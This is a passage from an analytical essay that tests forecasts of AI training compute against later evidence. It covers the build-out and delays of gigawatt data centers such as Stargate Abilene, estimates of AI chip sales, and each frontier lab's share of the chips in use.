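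Nesov and the commenter disagreed about how fast training compute would grow once spending stopped growing. Nesov estimated that Abilene would cost $22 billion to $28 billion and that a cluster on the same trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought companies probably couldn't pay for the 2030 cluster unless AI had become far more useful by then. If they couldn't, he expected training compute to grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The commenter expected a factor of 1.56, partly because chip makers would have to accept lower profit margins. Nesov replied that lower margins would take about three years off a slowdown that he expected to last more than two decades.

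Training data could also keep a lab from using all of Abilene for pretraining. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more data. For a model that uses one parameter in 32, Nesov estimated that the best ratio might be 240 tokens per active parameter, six times the ratio Meta had found for Llama 3. A 4e27 FLOP run would then need about 400 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed datasets held 36 trillion to 40 trillion. Experiments on much smaller datasets suggested that a lab could train on the same text about five times with little loss, but that would supply only about half the tokens needed.

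## Stargate and other gigawatt sites: announced and running capacity

A forecast that starts from one site, as Nesov's did from Abilene, depends on how much of the announced capacity is running by a given date. In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new Stargate sites. According to Construction Dive, this brought the project to nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment, ahead of schedule for its goal of 10 gigawatts and $500 billion by the end of the year. The goal counted planned capacity. Stargate's first building, in Abilene, began full operation around September, and its computing equipment could draw 0.1 gigawatts.

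### From announcement to training system

A company can announce a site before anyone has committed the money to build it. Construction then takes a year or more, and a finished building still needs power and working chips. A developer can use all the running chips for one training run only if a fast enough network connects them.

Announcements also differ in whether they give IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Facility power is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as high. Companies have reported the Stargate sites inconsistently, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). For example, the developer Vantage gives 1.4 gigawatts of IT power for its site in Shackelford County, Texas, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 gigawatts of facility power.

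In facility power, Stargate's sites in the United States stood roughly as follows in September 2026:

| State | Capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 10 GW | $500 billion |
| Financed | unclear | unclear |
| Under construction or running | more than 9 GW at seven sites | |
| Running, with power and chips | about 0.9 GW | $23 billion |
| Usable as one training system | at most 0.9 GW | |

About 9% of Stargate's announced power was running, but less than 5% of the announced money had gone into equipment and buildings in operation. The $500 billion budget comes to $50 billion per gigawatt, almost twice Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene. The budget may include costs that Epoch AI leaves out, or allow for more expensive chips. A forecaster who divided the budget by Abilene's cost per gigawatt would expect 19 gigawatts, nearly double what Stargate plans.

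Financing is hard to observe from outside. OpenAI and Oracle signed a $300 billion contract for 4.5 gigawatts, but Oracle has to pay for much of the construction before OpenAI pays for the computing. In the quarter it reported in September 2026, Oracle had capital expenditures of $28.5 billion and negative free cash flow of $5 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*).

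OpenAI's largest lease shows that only a small part of a site's announced capacity may have firm backing. In August 2026 the company signed a 20-year lease for a 10-gigawatt campus at a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that Nvidia was guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. Only 0.8 gigawatts has a start date, in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to continue through 2032.

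### Abilene, building by building

Land clearing in Abilene began at the end of May 2024. The plan was for eight buildings, each with 50,000 Blackwell GPUs and 103 megawatts of IT power. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that Crusoe aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts by 2026, which corresponds to all eight. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives this timeline:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
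|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite images |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | state filing, satellite images |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | estimate from earlier progress |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's statement |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | estimate from earlier progress |

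The two buildings of 2025 were roughly on time. Epoch AI took the second building's date from the completion date in a state filing, so that row can't show a delay of a few weeks. But two full buildings would hold 100,000 GB200 chips, and Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said in December that the company had delivered 96,000, according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Stock Draws Investor Attention After Buildout Of Some Data Centers*.

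The third and fourth buildings were harder to judge, even though the site is one of the most closely watched in the world. In mid-April 2026 Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational and put the site at 0.6 gigawatts of facility power. On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 megawatts was operational, which fits the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI then halved its estimate and moved the expected date for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Satellite images had shown that the third and fourth buildings looked complete from the outside, but not whether the chips inside were working.

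The latest company figure comes from Magouyrk, who said in September that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, to the customer. Oracle gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates 824 megawatts for November, assuming that the eighth building took as long as the third had from a similar stage of construction. If that is right, Abilene reached its planned size within the year Crusoe had aimed for, 29 months after land clearing began.

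The September 2025 announcement included 600 more megawatts near the existing Abilene site, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI’s infrastructure platform to open five new data centers* (2025). By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft had taken an adjacent 900-megawatt site. A forecaster who had counted the expansion as OpenAI's could still be right about the total number of chips in Abilene, but would be wrong about who uses them.

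### The other Stargate sites

None of the other six American sites had any computing equipment running when Epoch AI last updated its records. The table gives facility power, except for Abu Dhabi, where the figure is IT power:

| Site | Planned power | Latest observed state | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | steel frames for three buildings, April 2026 | late 2028 |
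| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | structural work, no finished roofs, June 2026 | end of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | frame and roof of first building underway, March 2026 | end of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | groundwork, March 2026 | end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | foundations, February 2026 | late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | some cleared land, February 2026 | unknown |
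| Abu Dhabi | 1.0 GW | two buildings partly built, November 2025 | January 2028 |

Some of these dates are much later than the companies first suggested. In September 2025 the New Mexico campus was expected to be delivered in 2026, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. OpenAI said that Milam County and Lordstown would reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, or by about March 2027. According to filings, the first Milam building would be ready for handover by October 2026, so part of that capacity may run on time, but most of it almost certainly won't. Lordstown has since banned future data centers.

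The New Mexico site needs natural gas to run up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. The state land commissioner twice rejected the pipeline's route, and its expected completion moved from August 2026 to February 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which would let it delay payments if events outside its control make the site late. Oracle still says the project is on schedule for its 2028 target.

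Bloomberg had reported wider delays before that, in December 2025. It said Oracle had delayed some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials, according to Fortune (2025). Oracle denied that any site was late (Ashraf, *Oracle Denies Data Center Delay Report After Shares Slide*).

Epoch AI's dates can't settle the dispute, because several include a deliberate margin. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* sets completion a year after the date in a stormwater permit. *OpenAI Stargate Milam* adds a year to the date that earlier sites suggest, and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* adds a year to the date when the utility expects to supply full power. The evidence is better for Shackelford County, where Vantage promised the first building for late 2026 but a state filing puts its completion in February 2027. *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* allows six more months to install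 and test the equipment, so the building would start running in August 2027.

The estimate for Abu Dhabi is the weakest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 200 megawatts for December 2026, but its latest satellite image is more than a year old.

### Rainier, Fairwater, Prometheus and Hyperion

Other companies' sites have similar gaps between the plan and the running capacity:

| Site | Promised | Running |
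|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier (Amazon for Anthropic) | 2.2 GW | 1,037 MW of IT power, October 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | hundreds of thousands of GPUs in early 2026 | about 175,000 GPUs since April 2026 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | a multi-gigawatt campus, online in 2026 | 471 MW of IT power, August 2026 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | 5 GW | none |

Companies sometimes call a site fully operational when only its first phase is running. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described Project Rainier, in New Carlisle, Indiana, as fully operational as of October 2025. At that time, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counted seven running buildings out of about 30 planned. The head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that month that about 500,000 chips were running, which is consistent with seven buildings. Epoch AI estimates that 18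 buildings were running a year later, enough to make New Carlisle the largest site by power in early November 2026. A newer Epoch AI ranking puts Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 megawatts.

w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports that Microsoft also called Fairwater fully operational in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center* reports that the original plan had three buildings with "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* counts only one building as running, with 446,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 175,000 GPUs if each is as fast as those in Abilene. Microsoft has expanded the plan to 11 buildings.

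Zuckerberg said Prometheus, Meta's site in Ohio, would come online in 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. It did, but at less than half its planned size. Meta put many of the chips in large tents to save construction time and then had to wait for gas power plants. Infrared video from late August showed four of the first six tents running, while Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes 12 others as looking finished but not yet connected to power.

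That page also lowers the figure for Prometheus in late May 2026. Epoch AI's record of the largest sites had listed 760,000 H100-equivalents, but the site's timeline now gives 419,000 for that month. With this revision, New Carlisle would have been the largest site in late May, at 686,000. The trend projection by Pilz and colleagues for June, 500,000, was 0.73 times New Carlisle's size, slightly closer than the 0.66 calculated from the older record.

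Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, has no chips running. A Meta spokesperson said in July 2026 that it should reach 2 gigawatts by 2030 and that there was no timeline for the full 5 gigawatts, according to Quartz (2026). Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence yet that the Louisiana site alone will reach 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects power stations for a load of 1.8 gigawatts to be in service in December 2026, a year before the first chips. Prometheus, by contrast, has had finished buildings without power.

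### How late the sites are

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power. These forecasts are a better test than company announcements, because they all use the same threshold. Applying Epoch AI's usual overhead to its later estimates of IT power gives approximate dates for comparison:

| Site | Forecast | Later estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
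| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | about 0.9 GW in July 2026 | not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January 2027 (projected) | 8 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

All five were late, with a median delay of four months. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the Atlanta site's IT power at 636 megawatts, and the site may simply be a little smaller than Epoch AI first thought. Part of the delay at Prometheus comes from a correction, since Epoch AI learned in April 2026 that several buildings there were not for AI. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so any of these dates could be off by months.

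Still, random errors would be unlikely to make all five forecasts too early. The other cases mostly show delays too, and these seem longer for sites that had barely begun construction. New Mexico's date moved from 2026 to 2028, and Milam's 18 months may become more than three years. The Financial Times reported that at least 47 large American data center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). Delays are therefore common, but their rate can't be calculated without the total number of projects.

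The computing power of the largest site had been doubling every seven months, so a four-month delay makes a forecast with the right growth rate about 1.5 times too high on any given date.

Hyperion is an exception, as Epoch AI still expects its first phase in January 2028, the same date it gave in November 2025. An Epoch AI essay from earlier in 2025 had expected the site in late 2029 or 2030. Companies have also enlarged several sites during construction, including Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin. Delays lower the capacity available on a given date, but total capacity at the end of the decade could still exceed the original plans. Cancelled or paused projects would reduce that total. In June 2026 Crusoe paused a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming at its customer's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

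### From gigawatts to FLOP/s

To convert a site's power to computing speed, a forecaster needs the power per chip. At its planned size, Abilene has 1.2 gigawatts of facility power for 400,000 GPUs, or 3,000 watts each. This covers the chip, its share of the server and network, and cooling. The calculation is then:

1.2 GW ÷ 3,000 watts per chip = 400,000 chips

400,000 chips × 2.5e15 FLOP/s = 1e21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic

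This is the low end of the 400,000 to 500,000 chips that Nesov assumed for a run of 4e27 to 5e27 FLOP.

The computing equipment alone draws about 2,060 watts per chip. Dividing the facility's 1.2 gigawatts by that figure would give 580,000 chips, which is 46% too many. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that 10 gigawatts would support 3.7 million GPUs of the same generation, or 2,700 watts each. At that rate, Abilene would hold 444,000 chips. The article's total of 2e22 FLOP/s for those 3.7 million GPUs fits their 8-bit speed, so the 16-bit total would be half as large.

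The choice of chip changes the answer more. The table applies the facility power per H100-equivalent from different cases to the same 1.2 gigawatts:

| Chips | Watts per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents | 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, Epoch AI's 2024 figure | 1,700 | 710,000 | 7e20 |
| Amazon's chips at New Carlisle | 1,520 | 790,000 | 8e20 |
| Blackwell chips at Abilene | 1,180 | 1.02 million | 1e21 |
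| Projected chips at New Mexico | 480 | 2.5 million | 2.5e21 |

The same power therefore gives 3.6 times as much computing speed in the last case as in the first. The figure for New Mexico is a projection from the trend in chip efficiency, so it would change if a delay led Oracle to install different chips. Ranking sites by power can put them in the wrong order for training. Among the sites already running, New Carlisle has 26% more IT power than Abilene's estimated 824 megawatts but 20% less computing speed.

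### One site or several for one model

Epoch AI treats nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, as one data center if they share an owner or operator, whether or not they share a network. Prometheus, for instance, combines Meta's own buildings and tents with space in other companies' data centers, and is spread across a business park.

Abilene is more likely to be a single large cluster. Epoch AI describes it as the expected site of OpenAI's largest cluster, and Oracle calls it a supercluster. But Oracle's count of delivered buildings doesn't show that one network connects them all at the speed a training run needs. If only pairs of buildings were connected that way, the largest cluster would have 255,000 H100-equivalents, and a run confined to it could use only a quarter of the full site. OpenAI could also reserve some buildings for serving its models.

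Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train large models across several campuses. They reported that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra this way. They expected four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, 15 to 50 miles apart, to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. They also expected OpenAI and Microsoft to build the first multi-gigawatt system by linking campuses across the country.

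Distance between sites slows the exchange of corrections that normally follows every batch. A signal takes about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, even without delays in network equipment. Slow chips also hold back the rest of a run. In one case at the Chinese company ByteDance, they gradually reduced utilization from 40% to 30%. Patel and colleagues expected labs to move toward methods that let sites work more independently and exchange corrections less often.

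Epoch AI later calculated that even the usual method could work over long distances. Its example divides a 10-gigawatt run among 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Each site processes different data, like the islands in Patel and Nishball's design. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, each update can take almost five seconds. If the exchange between sites takes less than a quarter of a second, it adds at most 5% to the training time.

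The signal would spend only 24 milliseconds in the fiber. Sending the corrections for a model with 72 trillion parameters would take most of the remaining time and require links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. It still expected companies to prefer a single campus as long as it could supply enough power, because separate sites mean more engineering work, more permits and more points of failure.

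Labs have trained models across buildings and sites, but no known example establishes that anyone has done so with several gigawatt sites. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested split training on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Together with the cross-campus runs that Pilz and colleagues acknowledged, these examples bear out the part of the 2024 prediction about using several sites, but the part about a multi-gigawatt system is harder to check.

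OpenAI may now have enough chips for a large training run across several sites. Abilene and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, which OpenAI probably uses, together have about 1.8 gigawatts of IT power if all of Abilene is running. The two Fairwater sites have a combined 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Abilene. Microsoft says it is building a network "to enable large-scale distributed training" across regions, and Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* presents Fairwater as a blueprint for linked sites. If Microsoft's network works as planned, a forecast that limits OpenAI's largest run to the chips at Abilene could be too low.

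The limit is even looser for reinforcement learning, because separate groups of chips can generate attempts at tasks without exchanging corrections after every batch. A developer could pretrain a model at one site and generate many of these attempts at other sites, so the model's total training compute could exceed what the largest cluster involved could do in the same time.

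## Chips produced and chips used by frontier labs, 2023 to 2026

If a developer can train across several sites, its total number of chips may limit a training run more than the size of its largest cluster does. Forecasters estimate that total from the world's supply of chips and the developer's share of it. Outsiders had little data on either until 2026, when Epoch AI published estimates of how many AI chips companies had sold, who owned them and who used them.

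### Counting chips from revenue

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them by dividing Nvidia's revenue by the price per chip. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, and its comments to investors indicate how much came from each generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates prices from analysts and press reports. In the year to January 2025, for instance, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. About 80% came from H100s and H200s (a version with more memory) at around $28,000 each, which gives 2.9 million chips. The full model's figure for calendar 2024 is 2.7 million.

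Prices are a weak point in this method. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes closer to $126 billion in revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. It therefore assumes somewhat higher prices and estimates 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell chips, its model gives 2.5 million, compared with Huang's figure of 3 million. These differences partly offset each other, so the model's total in H100-equivalents is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures.

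The other manufacturers' chips are harder to count. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the TPUs' price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on a company disclosure for Amazon and on analysts for Huawei. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36% after experts commented on it. In March, it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. This was a large correction for Amazon but lowered the world total by less than 5%.

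### World supply against the forecasts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put global AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates this figure to January 8, 2026. The Nvidia data used for the figure ended in October 2025. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

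Quarterly estimates that Epoch AI released in January make it possible to check earlier years too. The table adds them up and compares them with the production figures Dean gave for the AI 2027 scenario, all in H100-equivalents:

| | Dean | Epoch AI's later count | Overshoot factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2023 | 4M | 1.6M | 2.5 |
| New chips in 2024 | 5M | 5.3M | 0.94 |
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5M | 6.9M | 1.2 |
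| New chips in 2025 | 11M | about 13M | 0.84 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18M | about 20M | 0.9 |

Dean published his figures in April 2025, so only the last two rows are forecasts. His total for the end of 2025 was 10% too low, partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. He started from a stock about 24% too high and expected it to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it grew about 2.9-fold. The first row probably exaggerates his early error, because Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 and leave out the smaller manufacturers until 2024.

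These data also fit Aschenbrenner's estimate better than the world total of late 2025 suggested. He estimated 2024 shipments at 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents, and the 5.3 million in these data is just inside that range.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI underestimated supply. It expected 1.5 to 2 million H100s to ship that year, but the later count is 2.7 million, including H200s. Its growth forecast was more accurate. It assumed that GPU production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster, so new computing power would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. According to Epoch AI, the actual factor since 2024 has been about 2.5.

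More of the growth came from faster GPUs, and less from additional GPUs, than the study had assumed. In the first three quarters of 2025, Nvidia shipped 38% more of its main GPUs than in the same quarters of 2024, excluding the H20, a slower chip for China. That is near the bottom of the range for production. The average GPU was 2.1 times as fast, which accounted for most of the growth, because each Blackwell package combines two processors and counts as about 2.5 H100s. This doesn't refute the 44%, since average speed rises faster than its long-run pace in a year when a new generation arrives.

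The study's growth rates were about right, but its projections were too low because it started from too few chips. At those rates, two million H100s in 2024 would become 3.7 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, which implies sales of more than 8 million that year.

Companies sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would sell about 29 million more in 2026, bringing the total to 49 million by the end of that year. Dean's forecast of 40 million would then be almost 20% too low.

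TPU shipments fit this projection. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because Google was moving to faster TPUs. This total was 2.5 times the estimate for the third quarter of 2025. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's revenue from AI chips grew even faster, to 3.2 times its level a year earlier, but Broadcom also has customers other than Google.

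The projection could still prove wrong because Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by July 2026. Epoch AI also found some signs that growth in new capacity was slowing, though they weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations.

### Chips sold and chips running

Dean and Epoch AI define an H100-equivalent differently, but the two definitions agree for most chips, so the difference hardly affects the comparison.

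Old chips also have little effect on the total. Epoch AI, unlike Dean, doesn't subtract them, but the 2022 chips in its data add up to only about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Removing all of them would lower the 2025 total by less than 2%.

Installation delays have a much larger effect. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it needed about three months to put delivered hardware into service, and later that year it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the whole industry took three months, and 12 million if it took six.

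Dean's 18 million is therefore 0.9 times the number of chips sold, but 1.1 to 1.5 times the number running. The number sold matches Dean's method more closely, because Dean added up production and subtracted only old chips, but a training run can use only working chips. Assuming a three-month delay, about 39 million of the 49 million chips projected for the end of 2026 would be running, which is close to Dean's 40 million.

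The delay before a chip is put to use varies. Overheating racks held up many GB200 systems for months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received them. But Epoch AI points out that applying the typical delay to every chip can underestimate the number of chips running. When sales are growing quickly, chips that companies install immediately make up a large part of that number.

### The five largest users

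Epoch AI published estimates for five American labs in September 2026. Only OpenAI among them has disclosed its total capacity over several years, which it gave as electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

To convert this power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia had sold about a quarter earlier. The mix matters because one megawatt of IT power runs about 690 H100s, or about 480 GB200s, which are equivalent to 1,210 H100s. By this calculation, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

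The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's power figures include cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 10% chance that they do, in which case the fleet could be up to 30% smaller than estimated. Rounding matters most for 2023, when the reported 0.2 gigawatts could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. It implies 506,000 at the end of 2024, about 30% more than the estimate from power, so the estimate for that year is less certain.

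Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the intervals come from running each model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The last column here divides each median by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running if installation took three months:

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of running chips, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74M | 1.25M to 2.19M | 11% |
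| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58M | 1.01M to 2.55M | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19M | 0.84M to 1.72M | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00M | 0.61M to 1.64M | 6% |
| xAI | 203,000 | 0.62M | 0.55M to 0.70M | 4% |
| Total | 1.47M | 6.13M | | 38% |

The figure for Anthropic comes from its competitor OpenAI, which estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on computing that year, 42% as much as OpenAI. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them. About half of its power probably went to Trainium2 chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's but do less computation per watt than Blackwell chips.

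To estimate how many chips Google DeepMind used, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes 69% were running. Google's chief financial officer had said that about half of the company's AI computing went to Google Cloud, which includes business customers' use of Gemini. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the running chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing, which would leave little for Google's other internal uses if half went to the cloud.

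The estimate for Meta uses the same steps, with 2.3 million H100-equivalents owned, 74% of them running and 52% of the running chips going to the lab. The 52% is based partly on analysts' passing remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI says it is rough. The figure for xAI is much more certain because SpaceX has disclosed most of the chips at its two Colossus sites. A later run of the model gives 635,000 instead of 615,000, a difference well within the interval.

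### Owners and users

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Counting chips by owner would attribute about 25% of those sold to Google and almost none to OpenAI, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind used similar amounts.

Counting chips by user is also difficult because cloud companies run the labs' models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes the chips that do this work in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them, but leaves Microsoft's out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for them. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million. OpenAI probably couldn't move those chips to training, so it makes sense to leave them out when predicting a training run.

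In May 2026 Epoch AI concluded that most AI computing power didn't go to the leading labs. It estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the running chips, and that the total was probably still under half with Google's and Meta's labs included. The September estimates mostly support this. The medians for the five labs add up to 38% of the running chips if 16 million were running, but 51% if only 12 million were. The conclusion is probably right, but it depends on how quickly companies installed their chips.

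The rest of the chips have many uses. Meta and Google use large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller AI companies train their own language models, and other companies run models with downloadable weights. Some chips are used for work on images, sound, biology or robotics. No one has published a full breakdown of these uses.

The five labs' share of running chips has been growing. At the end of 2024, it was about 29%, assuming chips start running three months after they are produced.

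### Stock times share

OpenAI's share of the world's chips depends on whether the total includes chips still waiting for installation:

| End of year | Share of chips sold | Share of chips running (three-month delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7% | 10% |
| 2024 | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| 2025 | 8.7% | 10.9% |

The figures for 2023 are probably too high, because Epoch AI's data leave out some older chips. The later figures are close to Dean's. He put OpenAI's share at about 5% at the end of 2024 and assumed a lab share of 9% for Agent-1. He also expected the leading company's share to grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, and OpenAI's share of chips sold grew by a factor of 1.55 in 2025.

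Multiplying Dean's stock by his lab share gives:

18 million × 9% = 1.62 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million chips, so the overshoot factor is 0.93, with a range of 0.74 to 1.3 based on Epoch AI's interval. In the scenario, Agent-1 trains from July 2025 to February 2026, and OpenAI had far fewer chips at the start of that period than at the end. If its fleet grew steadily through 2025 and at the same rate in early 2026, it averaged about 1.4 million chips over the period, and Dean's figure was 15% too high.

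Both steps of the forecast therefore held up. Measured against chips sold, the predicted stock was 10% too low and the predicted share 3% too high, so there was little error to cancel. Measured against running chips, the stock was 13% too high and the share 17% too low, but these errors cancel. The product is the same under either measure because counting chips waiting to be installed raises the actual stock and lowers the actual share by the same factor. Multiplying the 20 million chips sold by OpenAI's 10.9% share of running chips would mix the two measures and give 2.2 million, which is 25% too many.

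DeepMind, rather than OpenAI, may have been the largest user. If DeepMind was at the top of its interval, 2.55 million, it used 16% of the running chips, and Dean's 9% is too low for the leading lab.

Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one lab would have 10% to 40% of the world's chips in 2030. That range could still prove right, but all except its lower end was too high for this period. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only just reached 10% of running chips, and DeepMind was close. Epoch AI's best guess for Google was 33%. Google had about a fifth of running chips at the end of both 2024 and 2025, and DeepMind had less than half of those.

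The study's ceiling for 2024 chips was 500,000 H100s for one lab, a quarter of an estimated supply of two million. Nvidia shipped 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year, and OpenAI added about 283,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 11% of the number Nvidia shipped. The supply estimate was 0.75 times actual shipments, and the share allowed for one lab was 2.4 times OpenAI's. These errors partly canceled, so the ceiling was 1.8 times what OpenAI added.

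Dean's next model, Agent-2, trains from April 2026 to March 2027, with its lab holding 14% of 38 million chips, or 5.3 million. OpenAI seems likely to reach that number. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Since newer chips provide more computing power for the same money, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's fleet to more than triple, which would put it above 5.2 million by the end of the year. Anthropic is growing faster, having spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

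The labs' fleets can't grow faster than the world's stock of chips indefinitely. Epoch AI considered a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's chips and quadruple their fleets each year while the world's stock triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once their share couldn't rise any further, their fleets could grow only as fast as the world's stock. To keep quadrupling, they would then need the industry to more than double its spending every year, from an amount already approaching $1 trillion.

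## How much of a lab's compute one training run used

Dean underestimated OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 by only about 7%, but he may have overestimated the compute used in the largest training run by a factor of roughly ten. Because his fleet estimate was close, most of the training-run error must come from how much of the fleet one run used, how long it ran, its utilization and its number format.

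### OpenAI's final runs in 2024

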